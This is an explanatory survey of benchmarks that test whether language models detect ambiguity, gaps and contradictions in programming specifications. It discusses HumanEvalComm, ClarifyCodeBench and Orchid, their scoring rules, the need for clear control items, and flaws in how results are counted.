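# Measuring whether language models detect ambiguity and contradictions in specifications

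## What counts as a faulty specification, and what a test of detection must contain

A specification states what a system, a program or a model should do, and a requirement is one statement in it. Most people write requirements in ordinary language. *nlrpBENCH* (Tichy, Landhäußer and Körner, 2014) cites market research that put the share of software requirements in unrestricted natural language at 79%. Ordinary language is easy to write, but a sentence can have two meanings, leave out a detail the programmer needs, or conflict with another sentence in the specification.

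A human developer who spots such a fault can ask the client about it. But a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) often gets one set of instructions and returns one piece of work, so any fault it overlooks ends up in that work. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how often models catch these faults. Readers can easily misread the scores unless they know what counted as a fault and what the model had to do about it.

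### One function in four versions

Wu and Fard (2024) created *HumanEvalComm* by manually rewriting each of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval to introduce faults. One problem, `incr_list`, describes a function that adds 1 to each number in a list.

| Version | Description | First worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4 |
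| Ambiguous | Return list with elements incremented by a number | 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4 |
| Incomplete | Return list with elements incremented | none |
| Contradictory | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 4, 5 |

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that lead to different behaviour. It is incomplete, or underspecified, when it lacks information needed to determine the intended behaviour. It is contradictory, or inconsistent, when two or more of its statements cannot all hold. In the last row, the sentence specifies adding 1 but the example adds 2, so no program can satisfy both.

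These definitions are looser than the classic ones, which the engineering association IEEE (1998) set out in its recommended practice for software requirements. Under the IEEE definitions, a requirement is unambiguous if it has only one interpretation. A specification is complete if it defines the response to every realisable class of input, valid or invalid. It is consistent if no subset of its requirements conflicts. Two requirements conflict if, for example, one calls for adding two inputs and the other for multiplying them. Almost no specification meets the IEEE definitions if they are taken literally. Even the clear version of `incr_list` does not define the response to a list that contains a word instead of a number. A model that complained about this would be correct under the IEEE definitions but still annoying to work with.

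*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the definition of ambiguity to differences in what the program does. A requirement is ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible interpretations, with behaviours *f* and *g*, such that *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)* for some input *x*. "Sort the array" is ambiguous because, given 3, 1, 2, an ascending sort returns 1, 2, 3 and a descending sort returns 3, 2, 1. Differences in wording that lead to the same program don't count.

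Whether an interpretation is plausible depends on what the reader knows. In *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) call a requirement ambiguous only if it still has several interpretations for a reader who knows the context. "Generate a dial tone" is clear for a telephone system used in one country but ambiguous for one used internationally, because national standards for the tone differ.

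Even a worked example can provide enough context to resolve an ambiguity, and this is a problem for the ambiguous row of the table. The phrase "a number" leaves the amount open, but the example beneath it shows each element going up by exactly 1. The function's first line also accepts only a list, so the caller cannot supply an amount. A competent programmer would add 1 without asking, and a test that scores this as a failure penalises a correct reading. Wu and Fard found the same problem across their dataset. Cutting "descendingly" from a sorting task may prompt no question, since the examples still show the order. Yang and colleagues remove the input and output examples before they rewrite a description.

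The border between ambiguity and incompleteness is also blurry. Deleting the amount from `incr_list` makes the text incomplete but also gives it many readings. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), every "ambiguous" task comes from deleting information, so that label covers much of what others call incompleteness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart. It adapts 48 tasks for agents (models that work in steps with software tools) and gives each one a full version, ambiguous versions and versions with missing information. In a task about counting the lines of a file, the ambiguous version is a request for a suitable summary, and the incomplete version identifies the file but not the required output. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the fault was in the goal, the context or the constraints. Two benchmarks that both report "ambiguity"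 scores may therefore measure problems of different difficulty.

### Inspection, word lists and shared collections

Engineers looked for these faults long before language models existed, mostly by reading. Kamsties and colleagues retell a case in which a requirement said to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank stayed above 100 metres for more than 4 seconds. The level varied continuously, so the requirement could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over those seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. With large, fast waves, the water could then rise dangerously high without triggering the shut-off.

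According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective remedy for ambiguity is to give a requirement to several people and compare their interpretations, but this is practical only for small sets of requirements. They consider checklists that simply ask "is the requirement ambiguous?" ineffective, because someone who sees only one reading has nothing to report. Their own method gave inspectors a list of ambiguity types and a procedure for tracing how requirements relate to each other. In experiments with students, a team of three reviewers spending 4.5 hours in total found 18% of the ambiguities, or 25% with a version of the method tailored to the domain. These rates are low for trained readers who knew what they were looking for, and a model's hit rate should be judged with that in mind. Many of the ambiguities were also harmless in practice, as people in a related experiment interpreted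 72% of them correctly.

In *QuARS*, Gnesi and Trentanni (2019) describe a tool of the same name that automates some of the reading. It searches a document for words that tend to signal problems: "possibly" for optional content, "adequate" or "fast" for vagueness, and "may" for weak obligations. A second, syntactic pass looks for problems such as pronouns with no named referent. By design, the tool leaves out anything that depends on the reader, so it doesn't cover the pump problem. Its makers report that false positives rarely exceeded 10% relative to actual defects.

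That figure doesn't hold everywhere. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini (2023) ran QuARS on six requirements for a coffee machine, and it flagged five of them. Two of the flags, for "always" and "any", were false positives. The example is tiny and they treat it as an illustration, but it shows how a word list can produce false positives. They also asked ChatGPT to find the ambiguities in the document. Like QuARS, it caught "suitable coin", "or" and "possibly". It also reported a possible contradiction and a real gap, but got no credit for them because they aren't ambiguities. A test with a narrow answer key can therefore count a correct observation as an error.

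Comparing tools requires shared texts with known faults, and for years each group tested on its own small examples. Tichy and colleagues assembled nlrpBENCH, a collection of over 50 requirement texts, some with lists of their flaws. In one trial, people had 15 minutes to search a video rental specification with 339 listed flaws. They found 14.0% unaided and 18.3% with RESI, a tool that points out suspect wording. On a shorter text with 95 flaws, the figures were 25.6% and 48.3%. The lists include misused articles and verbs turned into nouns alongside real gaps, so many of the 339 flaws would probably make no difference to a finished program. The number of flaws found is therefore hard to interpret without first deciding which flaws matter.

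### Three ways to test a model

The most direct test is to ask the model whether the text is faulty. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 300 clear programming tasks and 300 altered ones, of which 100 were ambiguous, 100 incomplete and 100 contradictory. It scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. Seven models, now well out of date, scored between −0.10 and 0.47 at telling clear tasks from unclear ones. When the models were asked for explanations, almost everything they pointed to was unclear or irrelevant.

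Asking a model directly whether a specification has problems shows what it can detect when told to look. It doesn't show much about what the model does in ordinary work, where nobody mentions that there might be a problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured the difference by presenting mathematics problems with planted errors, each with and without an instruction to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly reported the error in 74.2% of cases with the instruction and 4.0% without it. The instruction also changed the models' ranking. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 came first of fifteen, at 40.5%, and o4-mini came last. With it, o4-mini came second, ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Someone choosing between those two on the instructed scores alone would have picked o4-mini, even though it rarely reports errors without the instruction.

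A more realistic test lets the model choose between doing the task and asking a clarifying question, as Wu and Fard's prompt does. But the model's choice depends both on whether it saw a problem and on whether it thought the problem worth an interruption. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested data-science agents on pairs of clear and ambiguous tasks, under one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them. With the encouraging prompt, the agents asked many questions on the clear tasks. With the discouraging prompt, GPT-5.4 asked questions on 0% of the ambiguous tasks that no longer named the measure of success, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 5%. Changing the prompt can therefore greatly change how often the same model asks.

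A test also needs a rule for what counts as asking. Huang and colleagues count only an explicit request to the user or controller for information or permission, so an agent that privately weighs two readings and picks one gets no credit.

The remaining approach is to infer the model's reading from its output, without mentioning faults. This is easy with some of Stoisser and colleagues' tasks. In one, the original target is the number of bicycle rentals, in a column named "count". The altered version renames that column `val_1`, adds a decoy column `val_2` and calls the target "value". The agent's submission shows which column it chose. Across five models, agents that were not invited to ask questions chose the wrong column on 39–63% of the tasks.

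This method needs no cooperation from the model and catches the errors that do damage in practice. But it cannot distinguish an agent that never considered the second column from one that considered both and guessed. A correct choice is also no evidence of understanding, because the researchers built the decoys so that nothing in the data identified the right column.

Pass rates are an even weaker guide to detection. In Larbi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval tasks at the first attempt and 6.7% of the contradictory versions. The tests still checked for the original behaviour, so a program that followed the planted statement failed. A model could therefore notice every conflict and still show the full drop in pass rate. Yang and colleagues compare several programs written from the same text, which is close to the old method of comparing readers. Differences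 between the programs suggest that the text has more than one reading, but ordinary bugs also cause differences, and a model that strongly favours one reading may produce the same program every time from an ambiguous text.

### Hits, false alarms and the need for clear controls

Whichever way a model signals a fault, each item in a test has one of four outcomes.

| | Model reports a fault | Model reports no fault |
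| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty item | Hit | Miss |
| Clear item | False alarm | Correct silence |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of faulty items that the model reports as faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of clear items that it reports as faulty. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and false alarms. Here are the results of three imaginary models on a test with 100 faulty and 100 clear items.

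| Model | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "ambiguous" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads selectively | 70 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |

The top model has a perfect hit rate without using any information from the texts. Without the 100 clear items, it would win the comparison, because the hit rate would be the only measure left. A test therefore needs clear controls, which are sound specifications that show how often a model reports faults that aren't there. These controls also let us separate how well a model tells faulty items from sound ones (its sensitivity) from how much evidence it needs before it reports a fault (its criterion). The 50% in the precision column is what guessing gives when half the items are faulty, and it falls towards zero as faults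 become rarer.

Real systems show the same pattern in milder form. *CLEAT* (2026) compares its method for training agents to ask questions with other methods, using both vague and fully specified instructions. Methods that asked about equally often on the vague instructions differed substantially in how often they made the right decision across both kinds. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports separate figures for the share of vague tasks that drew a question and the share of clear tasks that the model answered directly, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. In Stoisser and colleagues' tests with the renamed columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro under the discouraging prompt asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and 0% of the clear ones, and both numbers are needed to judge how well it did.

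A control should differ from the faulty version in the fault and as little else as possible. Larbi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their faulty versions, and one of these versions called a triangular prism a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". A model could label that text unclear merely because it sounds odd. A control can also contain a fault that its writers missed, and a model that finds the fault is then wrongly counted as raising a false alarm.

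### From noticing a fault to resolving it

Reporting a fault is only part of handling it. A model given the description "incremented by a number", with no examples, may notice in its reasoning that the amount is unspecified. It may also tell the user that the description is unclear, or identify "a number" as the source of the problem. It may resolve the ambiguity by setting out the possible readings, or by asking which amount to add and then using the answer. Yang and colleagues grade answers on a similar scale, from unaware through detection and localization to what they call tackling. The grades are based on what the answer contains, so a model that notices the fault but doesn't mention it counts as unaware.

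Some models notice a fault but answer anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) examines the reasoning of models on problems that lack a needed fact. Most suspected early on that the problem might be unsolvable, but only a very small portion held to that suspicion and declined to answer. In about 20% of the failures on such problems in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask, but answered anyway. Stoisser and colleagues compared their agents' working notes with the final answers. Even where the notes acknowledged the ambiguity, the share of answers that flagged it in a way the user could act on never exceeded 4%. A doubt in the working notes shows that the model noticed a fault, but a model may also notice one without writing it down.

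A test should require the model to locate the fault, because a model can say "this is unclear" or ask an unrelated question without having found it. On the clear tasks with named columns, under the prompt that encouraged questions, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. If a test counts every question as a hit, a model that habitually asks about formatting will appear to detect faults even when it has missed them.

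Resolving the fault seems to be the easier part once an agent asks the right question. When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question of a second model that had the answer, the share of ambiguous tasks on which Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the intended column rose from 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's share rose from 27% to 71%. The second model always gave truthful, relevant answers, which real clients do not, so these gains are closer to an upper bound than to what can be expected in practice.

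## HumanEvalComm and ClarifyCodeBench: coding tasks altered so that a model should ask

HumanEvalComm and ClarifyCodeBench both take programming problems with sound descriptions, introduce flaws into the descriptions, and let a model either write code or ask a question. Because the researchers introduced the flaws, they know what a useful question would be about. HumanEvalComm's flaws are reworded, missing and false statements, while ClarifyCodeBench's are all deletions.

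### Altering 164 problems by hand

HumanEvalComm has three altered versions of each of the 164 HumanEval problems, each with one fault. Some problems also have versions with two faults, wherever the combined text differed from both single-fault versions. A software engineer with almost ten years in industry made the changes, and a second engineer with more than fifteen reviewed them. According to Wu and Fard, the changes took about 100 hours and the review another 30.

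| Fault | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 164 |
| Contradictory | 164 |
| Incomplete | 164 |
| Ambiguous and contradictory | 162 |
| Ambiguous and incomplete | 74 |
| Contradictory and incomplete | 34 |
| Total | 762 |

Each change had to raise questions that a programmer would need answered before writing correct code. Deleting content met this standard easily. For the contradictory versions, the engineers mostly changed the outputs of the worked examples so that they conflicted with the description.

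The ambiguous versions were harder to write. Wu and Fard acknowledge that a model often had no need to ask a question when a task was only ambiguous, as in the sorting task whose examples still showed the order. They therefore added something incorrect as well. For instance, they would write "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)" rather than just delete "descendingly".

This changes what the "ambiguous" label means. In the paper's definitions, an ambiguous version combines a correct requirement with an incorrect one in the description, and a contradictory version puts the incorrect one in the examples. The two categories differ mainly in where the wrong statement is. A model that asks about "descendingly or ascendingly" may only be reacting to an odd parenthesis that few clients would write. That is much easier than noticing a second reading of a normal-sounding sentence, which the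 engineers in the pump case failed to do. The label is also inconsistent, since the ambiguous version of `incr_list` has no false statement.

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same pair and four others, defines the three faults in set notation. Let *H* be the set of programs that satisfy every stated requirement, and *H′* the set of programs that do what the user wants. A problem is ambiguous if *H* contains programs outside *H′*, incomplete if adding some missing requirement would shrink *H* to *H′*, and contradictory if *H* is empty. Every incomplete problem is therefore also ambiguous. The paper's example of ambiguity is `incr_list` again, this time without the worked examples that settled the amount.

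Wu and colleagues also found problems in HumanEvalComm that the engineers hadn't changed enough to make a model ask, and they reworded these for a second version of the dataset. They say they did this because models asked less often than expected. A model may not ask because the item has no real fault, and then it makes sense to repair the item. But a model may also not ask because it missed a real fault, and rewording those items makes the test easier where models did badly.

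### What counted as a question

The prompt told each model to either return only Python code "or ask clarifying questions". Wu and Fard define the Communication Rate as the share of first responses that contain no code. A judge model, GPT-3.5, then used the original and altered descriptions to grade and answer any questions. The Good Question Rate is the share of first responses whose questions got the top grade. In a second round, the tested model had to write code using the answers.

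| Model | Communication Rate | Good Question Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| CodeLlama | 10.2% | 37.6% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 4.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 30.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 37.9% | 58.7% |

The headline finding, that more than 60% of responses were code, describes the best of these five models. The worst wrote code about 95% of the time. All five are long out of date, and four were small even in 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

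The last four rows of the table cannot be right. Both rates are shares of all first responses, so the rate of good questions can't exceed the rate of questions. Yet CodeQwen is listed as asking questions in 4.8% of its responses and good questions in 41.7%. Wu and Fard explain that the open models often mixed explanations with their code, and that the judge sometimes graded these explanations as good questions.

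The judge also supplied missing information when the models hadn't asked for it. Six graduate students checked a sample of 60 problems per model and found that, for the four open models, the judge did this after 32.5% to 40.7% of the responses that contained no question. The models then used this information to write their final code, so their pass rates on the altered problems are poor evidence that they noticed the alterations.

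The Communication Rate is simpler and agreed better with the students' labels, to within 10 percentage points, but it can count responses that ask no question. One altered problem describes the area of a triangle, and its example gives 15 for a side of 5 and a height of 3, when the correct area is 7.5. CodeLlama wrote the standard formula, added a comment that the output would be 15, and asked nothing. The response still counted as communication because it mixed text with code.

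Wu and colleagues later replaced this measure by having GPT-4o mini decide whether each response asked a question. They had also reworded some problems to draw more questions, but the rates fell for all four open models. DeepSeek Coder dropped from 30.8% to 24.1% overall, and from 15.0% to 1.8% on the contradictory problems, while CodeQwen dropped to zero. The drop despite the rewording suggests that some responses previously counted as questions probably did not ask any.

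Several models asked questions most often when problems were incomplete. ChatGPT asked questions on 31.7% of the incomplete problems, compared with 5.8% of the ambiguous ones and 5.8% of the contradictory ones. Wu and Fard suggest that contradictions take more reasoning to detect. Models may also not need to ask about many contradictions, because the engineers usually left the correct description in place. A model could follow the description, ignore the examples and pass the tests. ChatGPT solved 53.3% of the contradictory problems, compared with 65.6% of the originals and 28.0% of the incomplete versions.

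### Questions about problems with nothing wrong

The 164 original problems are natural controls because they are clear. Wu and Fard ran models on them but report mainly pass rates. The only asking rate they give for the originals is ChatGPT's, from a side experiment in which they deleted random stretches of text. With nothing deleted, ChatGPT asked questions about 3.3% of the problems, averaged over five runs.

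ChatGPT's 31.7% on incomplete problems is far above 3.3%, but its 5.8% on ambiguous problems is not, since that is nine or ten problems out of 164 compared with about five. The same is true of the contradictory problems. We can't tell from numbers this small whether ChatGPT detected ambiguity or contradiction at all.

In the side experiment, ChatGPT rarely asked questions unless more than half of a problem's text was deleted. It asked questions on 1.8% of problems with 30% of the text deleted and 5.5% with half deleted. With 90% deleted, it asked on 54.1% and wrote code for the rest.

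Controls matter even more for Okanagan, an agent that Wu and Fard built on GPT-3.5. It first writes code, and then a second prompt tells it to ask questions if the requirements are incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous. If it asks any, it gets answers and rewrites the code. Okanagan asked questions on 72.7% of the altered problems, by far the highest Communication Rate among the systems that used GPT-3.5. It also asked questions on some of the original problems, but Wu and Fard don't report the rate.

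The pass rates on the original, clear problems give a rough estimate of how often Okanagan asked unnecessary questions, because a question in place of code counted as a failure. Okanagan passed 27.5% of these problems, compared with 65.6% for GPT-3.5 alone. If it was equally likely to ask about problems it would have solved and problems it would have failed, it asked about roughly 58% of them. A 73% hit rate is not very impressive alongside a 58% false alarm rate, which the Communication Rate alone does not show.

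Training can raise the asking rate too. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder on about 30,000 faulty problems that Google's Gemini had written, each paired with suitable questions. The best version of the resulting model, also called ClarifyCoder, asked questions on 63.6% of the altered problems, up from 24.1%. It still solved 74.9% of the originals, about the same as before. That would be good evidence that the model doesn't ask needless questions if it was free to ask them in that run, but Wu and colleagues don't state whether it was. The share of altered problems it solved after the question round fell from 42.0% to 29.4%.

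### Deletions with an answer key

*ClarifyCodeBench*, published in July 2026, avoids false statements. It uses problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming competition problems. Two doctoral students altered these problems only by deleting text. For each gap, they wrote one key question and took the answer from the deleted text. Of the 419 problems, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three, for a total of 690 gaps.

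This method doesn't introduce odd phrases that give the fault away, and the edit determines the answer key. The students also checked that each shortened text read naturally and that a reader couldn't reliably work out the missing information from what remained.

That second check is difficult because problem descriptions often repeat information. *ClarifyCodeBench* presents three failures in detail, and in two of them the deletion doesn't seem to have created a gap.

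In one, a program manages a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and processes up to 100 commands that each add a card or remove the top one. The students deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has at least one card. A reader could work this out without the sentence, because a stack that starts with 100 cards can't run out before the last of 100 commands. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, even though the description still mentioned the 100 cards at the start.

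Another problem is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The students deleted the example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The model appended the reversed string, which would turn ABC into ABCCBA. This is not the shortest palindrome, even though the text still included the word "shortest".

A good programmer would have no reason to ask in either case, yet the benchmark counts the model's failure to ask as a miss. The remaining failure involves a person on a map who can kick down walls up to two cells away. The deleted sentence explained what happens when those cells are outside the map, so deleting it left a real gap. But the program failed because it was too slow, which *ClarifyCodeBench* attributes partly to an inefficient way of storing the map. Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 690 gaps are empty, but they show that the students' checks missed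 some.

The test runs as a loop:

1. The model receives the shortened problem. Its instructions are to ask exactly one question if it finds an ambiguity, and otherwise to return the final code.
2. If it asks, a judge model (GPT-4o) compares the question with the key questions three times and goes with the majority.
3. If the question matches, the model receives the deleted information. If not, it receives a standard reply that there is no ambiguity on that point.
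4. The loop repeats until the model returns code or reaches six rounds.

The judge agreed well with human labels on a sample, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The standard reply is more worrying, because it is false when a model asks about a real gap that the students overlooked, and the question then counts as a wasted turn.

All 419 problems are meant to be faulty, so the benchmark has no control problems where a model shouldn't need to ask. The paper also includes results for the complete versions, but only how often the models solved them.

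### Scoring the order and number of questions

*ClarifyCodeBench* introduces two scores. The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR) borrows a formula from the evaluation of search engines, where a relevant result is worth more if it appears higher in the list. Here a key question is worth more if the model asks it earlier. Let *n* be the number of questions the model asks and *K* the number of key questions. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if question *i* matches a key question that the model hasn't already covered, and 0 otherwise. Then:

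DCG = *h₁*/log₂(2) + *h₂*/log₂(3) + … + *hₙ*/log₂(*n* + 1)

IDCG = 1/log₂(2) + 1/log₂(3) + … up to the smaller of *n* and *K* terms

TKQR = DCG / IDCG

The first four turns are worth 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. IDCG is the score an ideal questioner would get over only the turns that the model used, so a model can get a full TKQR while leaving gaps open. Suppose a problem has three gaps, and a model asks one correct question and then writes code. Its DCG is 1 and, since *n* is 1, its IDCG is also 1. Its TKQR is therefore 1, even though two gaps remain. If IDCG covered all three key questions, it would be 2.13 and the TKQR would be 0.47.

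Optimal Round Adherence (ORA) measures whether the model asked the right number of questions. If *R* is the ideal number of rounds, then:

ORA = exp(−(*n* − *R*)² / 2σ²), where σ ≈ 0.425*R*

The value of σ makes the score drop to 0.5 when *n* is off by half of *R*. The definition sets *R* to the number of key questions plus one, to include the round for writing the code, but *n* counts only question rounds. Taken literally, if a task has three key questions, a model that asks exactly those three gets 0.84, and a model that adds a needless fourth gets 1.

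The paper links to no code that would settle the matter. The published scores can settle it, however, because each reading limits what scores are possible:

- **The coding round counts in both *n* and *R*.** A model that never asked anything would then average about 0.38 over the 419 problems. Qwen3-235B scored 0.13 while asking 0.46 questions per problem, and that is too few questions to drag the average down so far.
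- **It counts only in *R*, as the definition has it.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem with reasoning turned off. Even with the most favourable placement, these could bring its score to only 0.20, but its published score is 0.22.
- **It counts in neither.** This reading is compatible with the published scores. It also matches the published differences between actual and ideal numbers of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54 questions per problem, 0.10 fewer than the ideal, so the ideal must average about 1.64. The average number of gaps is 1.65.

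ORA was therefore most likely computed with *R* equal to the number of gaps. The table below shows a problem with three gaps, using this value of *R* for ORA and the printed formula for TKQR. The published averages are too coarse to show whether the TKQR cut-off was applied as printed.

| Questions before coding | Gaps filled | TKQR | ORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right, right | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
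| Right, wrong, right, right | 3 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Right | 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| None | 0 | 0/0, presumably set to 0 | 0.06 |

On TKQR, the model that fills one gap and stops scores higher than the model that fills all three but asks one wrong question. ORA penalises the early stop, but it doesn't depend on what the questions are about, so three useless questions get full marks. Neither score measures the share of gaps the model found, which would be easier to interpret.

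### Results for six models

*ClarifyCodeBench* covers six models from 2024 and 2025, one of them both with and without reasoning. The last column includes any answers the model got by asking.

| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | ORA | Solved, complete text | Solved, text with gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
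| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 comes first on both question scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is near the bottom, but its low scores don't show that it is bad at recognising gaps. A model's TKQR on a problem can't exceed the number of key questions it found there, so Claude without reasoning found an average of at least 0.12 key questions per problem while asking 0.29 questions. At least two in five of its questions were therefore on target. Gemini asked more questions than there were gaps, yet on problems with a single gap it found that gap only 27% of the time. Claude seems to have asked fewer questions than Gemini but aimed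 them better. TKQR still ranks Gemini far above Claude because it gives no credit for leaving a question unasked.

Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to better programs. When the problem descriptions had gaps, GPT-4o, Claude without reasoning, DeepSeek and GPT-5 each solved about 78% as many problems as they did with complete descriptions, although DeepSeek asked five times as many questions as Claude. Gemini asked the most questions and solved 68% as many. Claude may have matched DeepSeek with fewer questions because it was good at guessing what was missing, or because many of the gaps had an obvious answer.

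A model may also have seen the original problems in training. *ClarifyCodeBench* gives this leakage as a reason why the results may overestimate the models. Leakage can raise the scores for the programs they write, but it could just as well lower the scores for their questions, because a model that remembers the complete problem has nothing to ask about. Wu and colleagues suspect something similar with CodeQwen, which solved 47.6% of their altered problems without asking any questions.

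The evidence that reasoning doesn't improve questioning is thin, because only Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it solved slightly more of the complete problems (50.0% against 48.8%) but fewer of those with gaps. Its TKQR didn't change, which suggests that reasoning didn't help it ask. The two runs also had different output limits, 8,192 tokens with reasoning and 1,024 without. GPT-5 ran only with reasoning, so it has no baseline.

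*ClarifyCodeBench* also reports that performance falls as the number of gaps grows. On problems with one gap, the best model found it 30% of the time. On problems with two, the best model found both 8% of the time, and on problems with three, every model found all of them close to 0% of the time.

But a model will find both of two gaps less often than it finds a single gap, even if neither is harder to find. Gemini, the model with the 8% rate, found 27% of the single gaps. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find both in 7% of the two-gap problems and all three in 2% of the three-gap problems, or one problem out of 51. The published rates are close to this, so they don't show that several gaps together confuse a model. But they do mean that a user whose request is unclear in several places will rarely be asked all the necessary questions.

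The results by type of gap need similar caution. Three models found 100% of the gaps about numerical precision and 66.7% of those about units. No model found more than 12.5% of the gaps about comparison rules, such as how to break ties, or more than 16.7% of those about what belongs in a collection. *ClarifyCodeBench* takes this to mean that models handle explicit local details better than hidden logic. This is plausible, but percentages like 66.7, 12.5 and 16.7 are typical of very small groups (two out of three, or one out of eight), so a couple of problems could change the pattern.

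### What the option to ask changes

In both benchmarks, the prompt tells the model that it may respond with a question, which most real requests don't mention. The prompts also hint that some tasks may need a question, and the one in *ClarifyCodeBench* requires the model to check for ambiguity before it writes code. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would ask in ordinary use. A low score is more informative, because the model didn't ask even when it had permission.

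Wu and Fard measured the effect of the wording by trying several prompts with GPT-3.5:

| Set-up | Communication Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 14.2% |
| Reworded prompt that explains when to ask | 27.2% |
| Similar prompt plus an example of good questions | 17.7% |
| Okanagan, with a separate step for questions | 72.7% |

The same model's rate varies by a factor of five, which is more than the gap between ChatGPT and the best of the other four models under the original prompt. AgentCoder, an existing coding agent, never asked a question, even after being adapted so that it could.

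The same change can also affect models differently. Wu and colleagues told two models to reason step by step before choosing whether to ask. CodeLlama's asking rate fell to zero, while DeepSeek Coder did better with this instruction than with examples. A ranking based on a single prompt may therefore partly reflect which model the prompt suits. Running each model under several prompts, on clear as well as faulty problems, would show whether the ranking holds.

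Both benchmarks also leave out a common response, which is to write the code and mention the assumption behind it, so a model that does this gets no credit for noticing the gap. HumanEvalComm's prompt requires code alone, and in ClarifyCodeBench any code ends the exchange. One of ClarifyCodeBench's sample questions is whether each answer should go on a separate line. Many users would prefer a program that prints answers on separate lines and a note saying so, since a wrong guess takes seconds to fix.

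Asking questions also has unusually few drawbacks in these tests. The answer arrives at once, and in *ClarifyCodeBench* a matching question gets exactly the information that the students deleted. A real client might take a day to respond, so asking less often than the benchmark rewards could still be sensible in real work.

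## Orchid: ambiguous rewrites and programs that diverge

HumanEvalComm and ClarifyCodeBench both let a model ask clarifying questions before it writes code. *Assessing the Impact of Requirement Ambiguity on LLM-based Function-Level Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid to study what happens when a model can't ask. Models write code from ambiguous descriptions, and the researchers run the programs. In a separate test, they ask the models directly whether a description is ambiguous.

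### Two readings, two outputs

Orchid uses the behavioural definition of ambiguity given earlier, under which a requirement is ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for some input. One task is to write a function that will "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers and keep the rest in order. Two programs that fit this wording give different outputs for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. One deletes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. The other keeps the first copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

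Running the programs shows that two readings differ, but not that both are plausible. Someone still has to judge plausibility, and Orchid's examples, which cover four types of ambiguity, show how hard that is.

| Type | Source of the ambiguity | Example | Two readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | A word | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | Literal text, or a search expression with wildcards |
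| Syntactic | The grammar | Sort the list and return the unique elements in "it" | The sorted list, or the original list |
| Semantic | A phrase or sentence | Remove duplicate occurrences | Delete every copy, or all but the first |
| Vagueness | A missing detail | Return the product of the digits | All the digits, or only the odd ones |

Only the semantic example is convincing. In the lexical example, the function name `filter_by_substring` and the argument name `substring` suggest literal text. In the syntactic example, the second reading makes the sorting pointless.

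The vague example isn't ambiguous. The original HumanEval task asks for the product of the odd digits, but the rewrite drops "odd", so nothing in the text suggests leaving out the even ones. A programmer who multiplies all the digits follows the description but fails the task. Four examples can't show how common such items are, though a paper's examples are probably among its better items.

### Three agents and a human check

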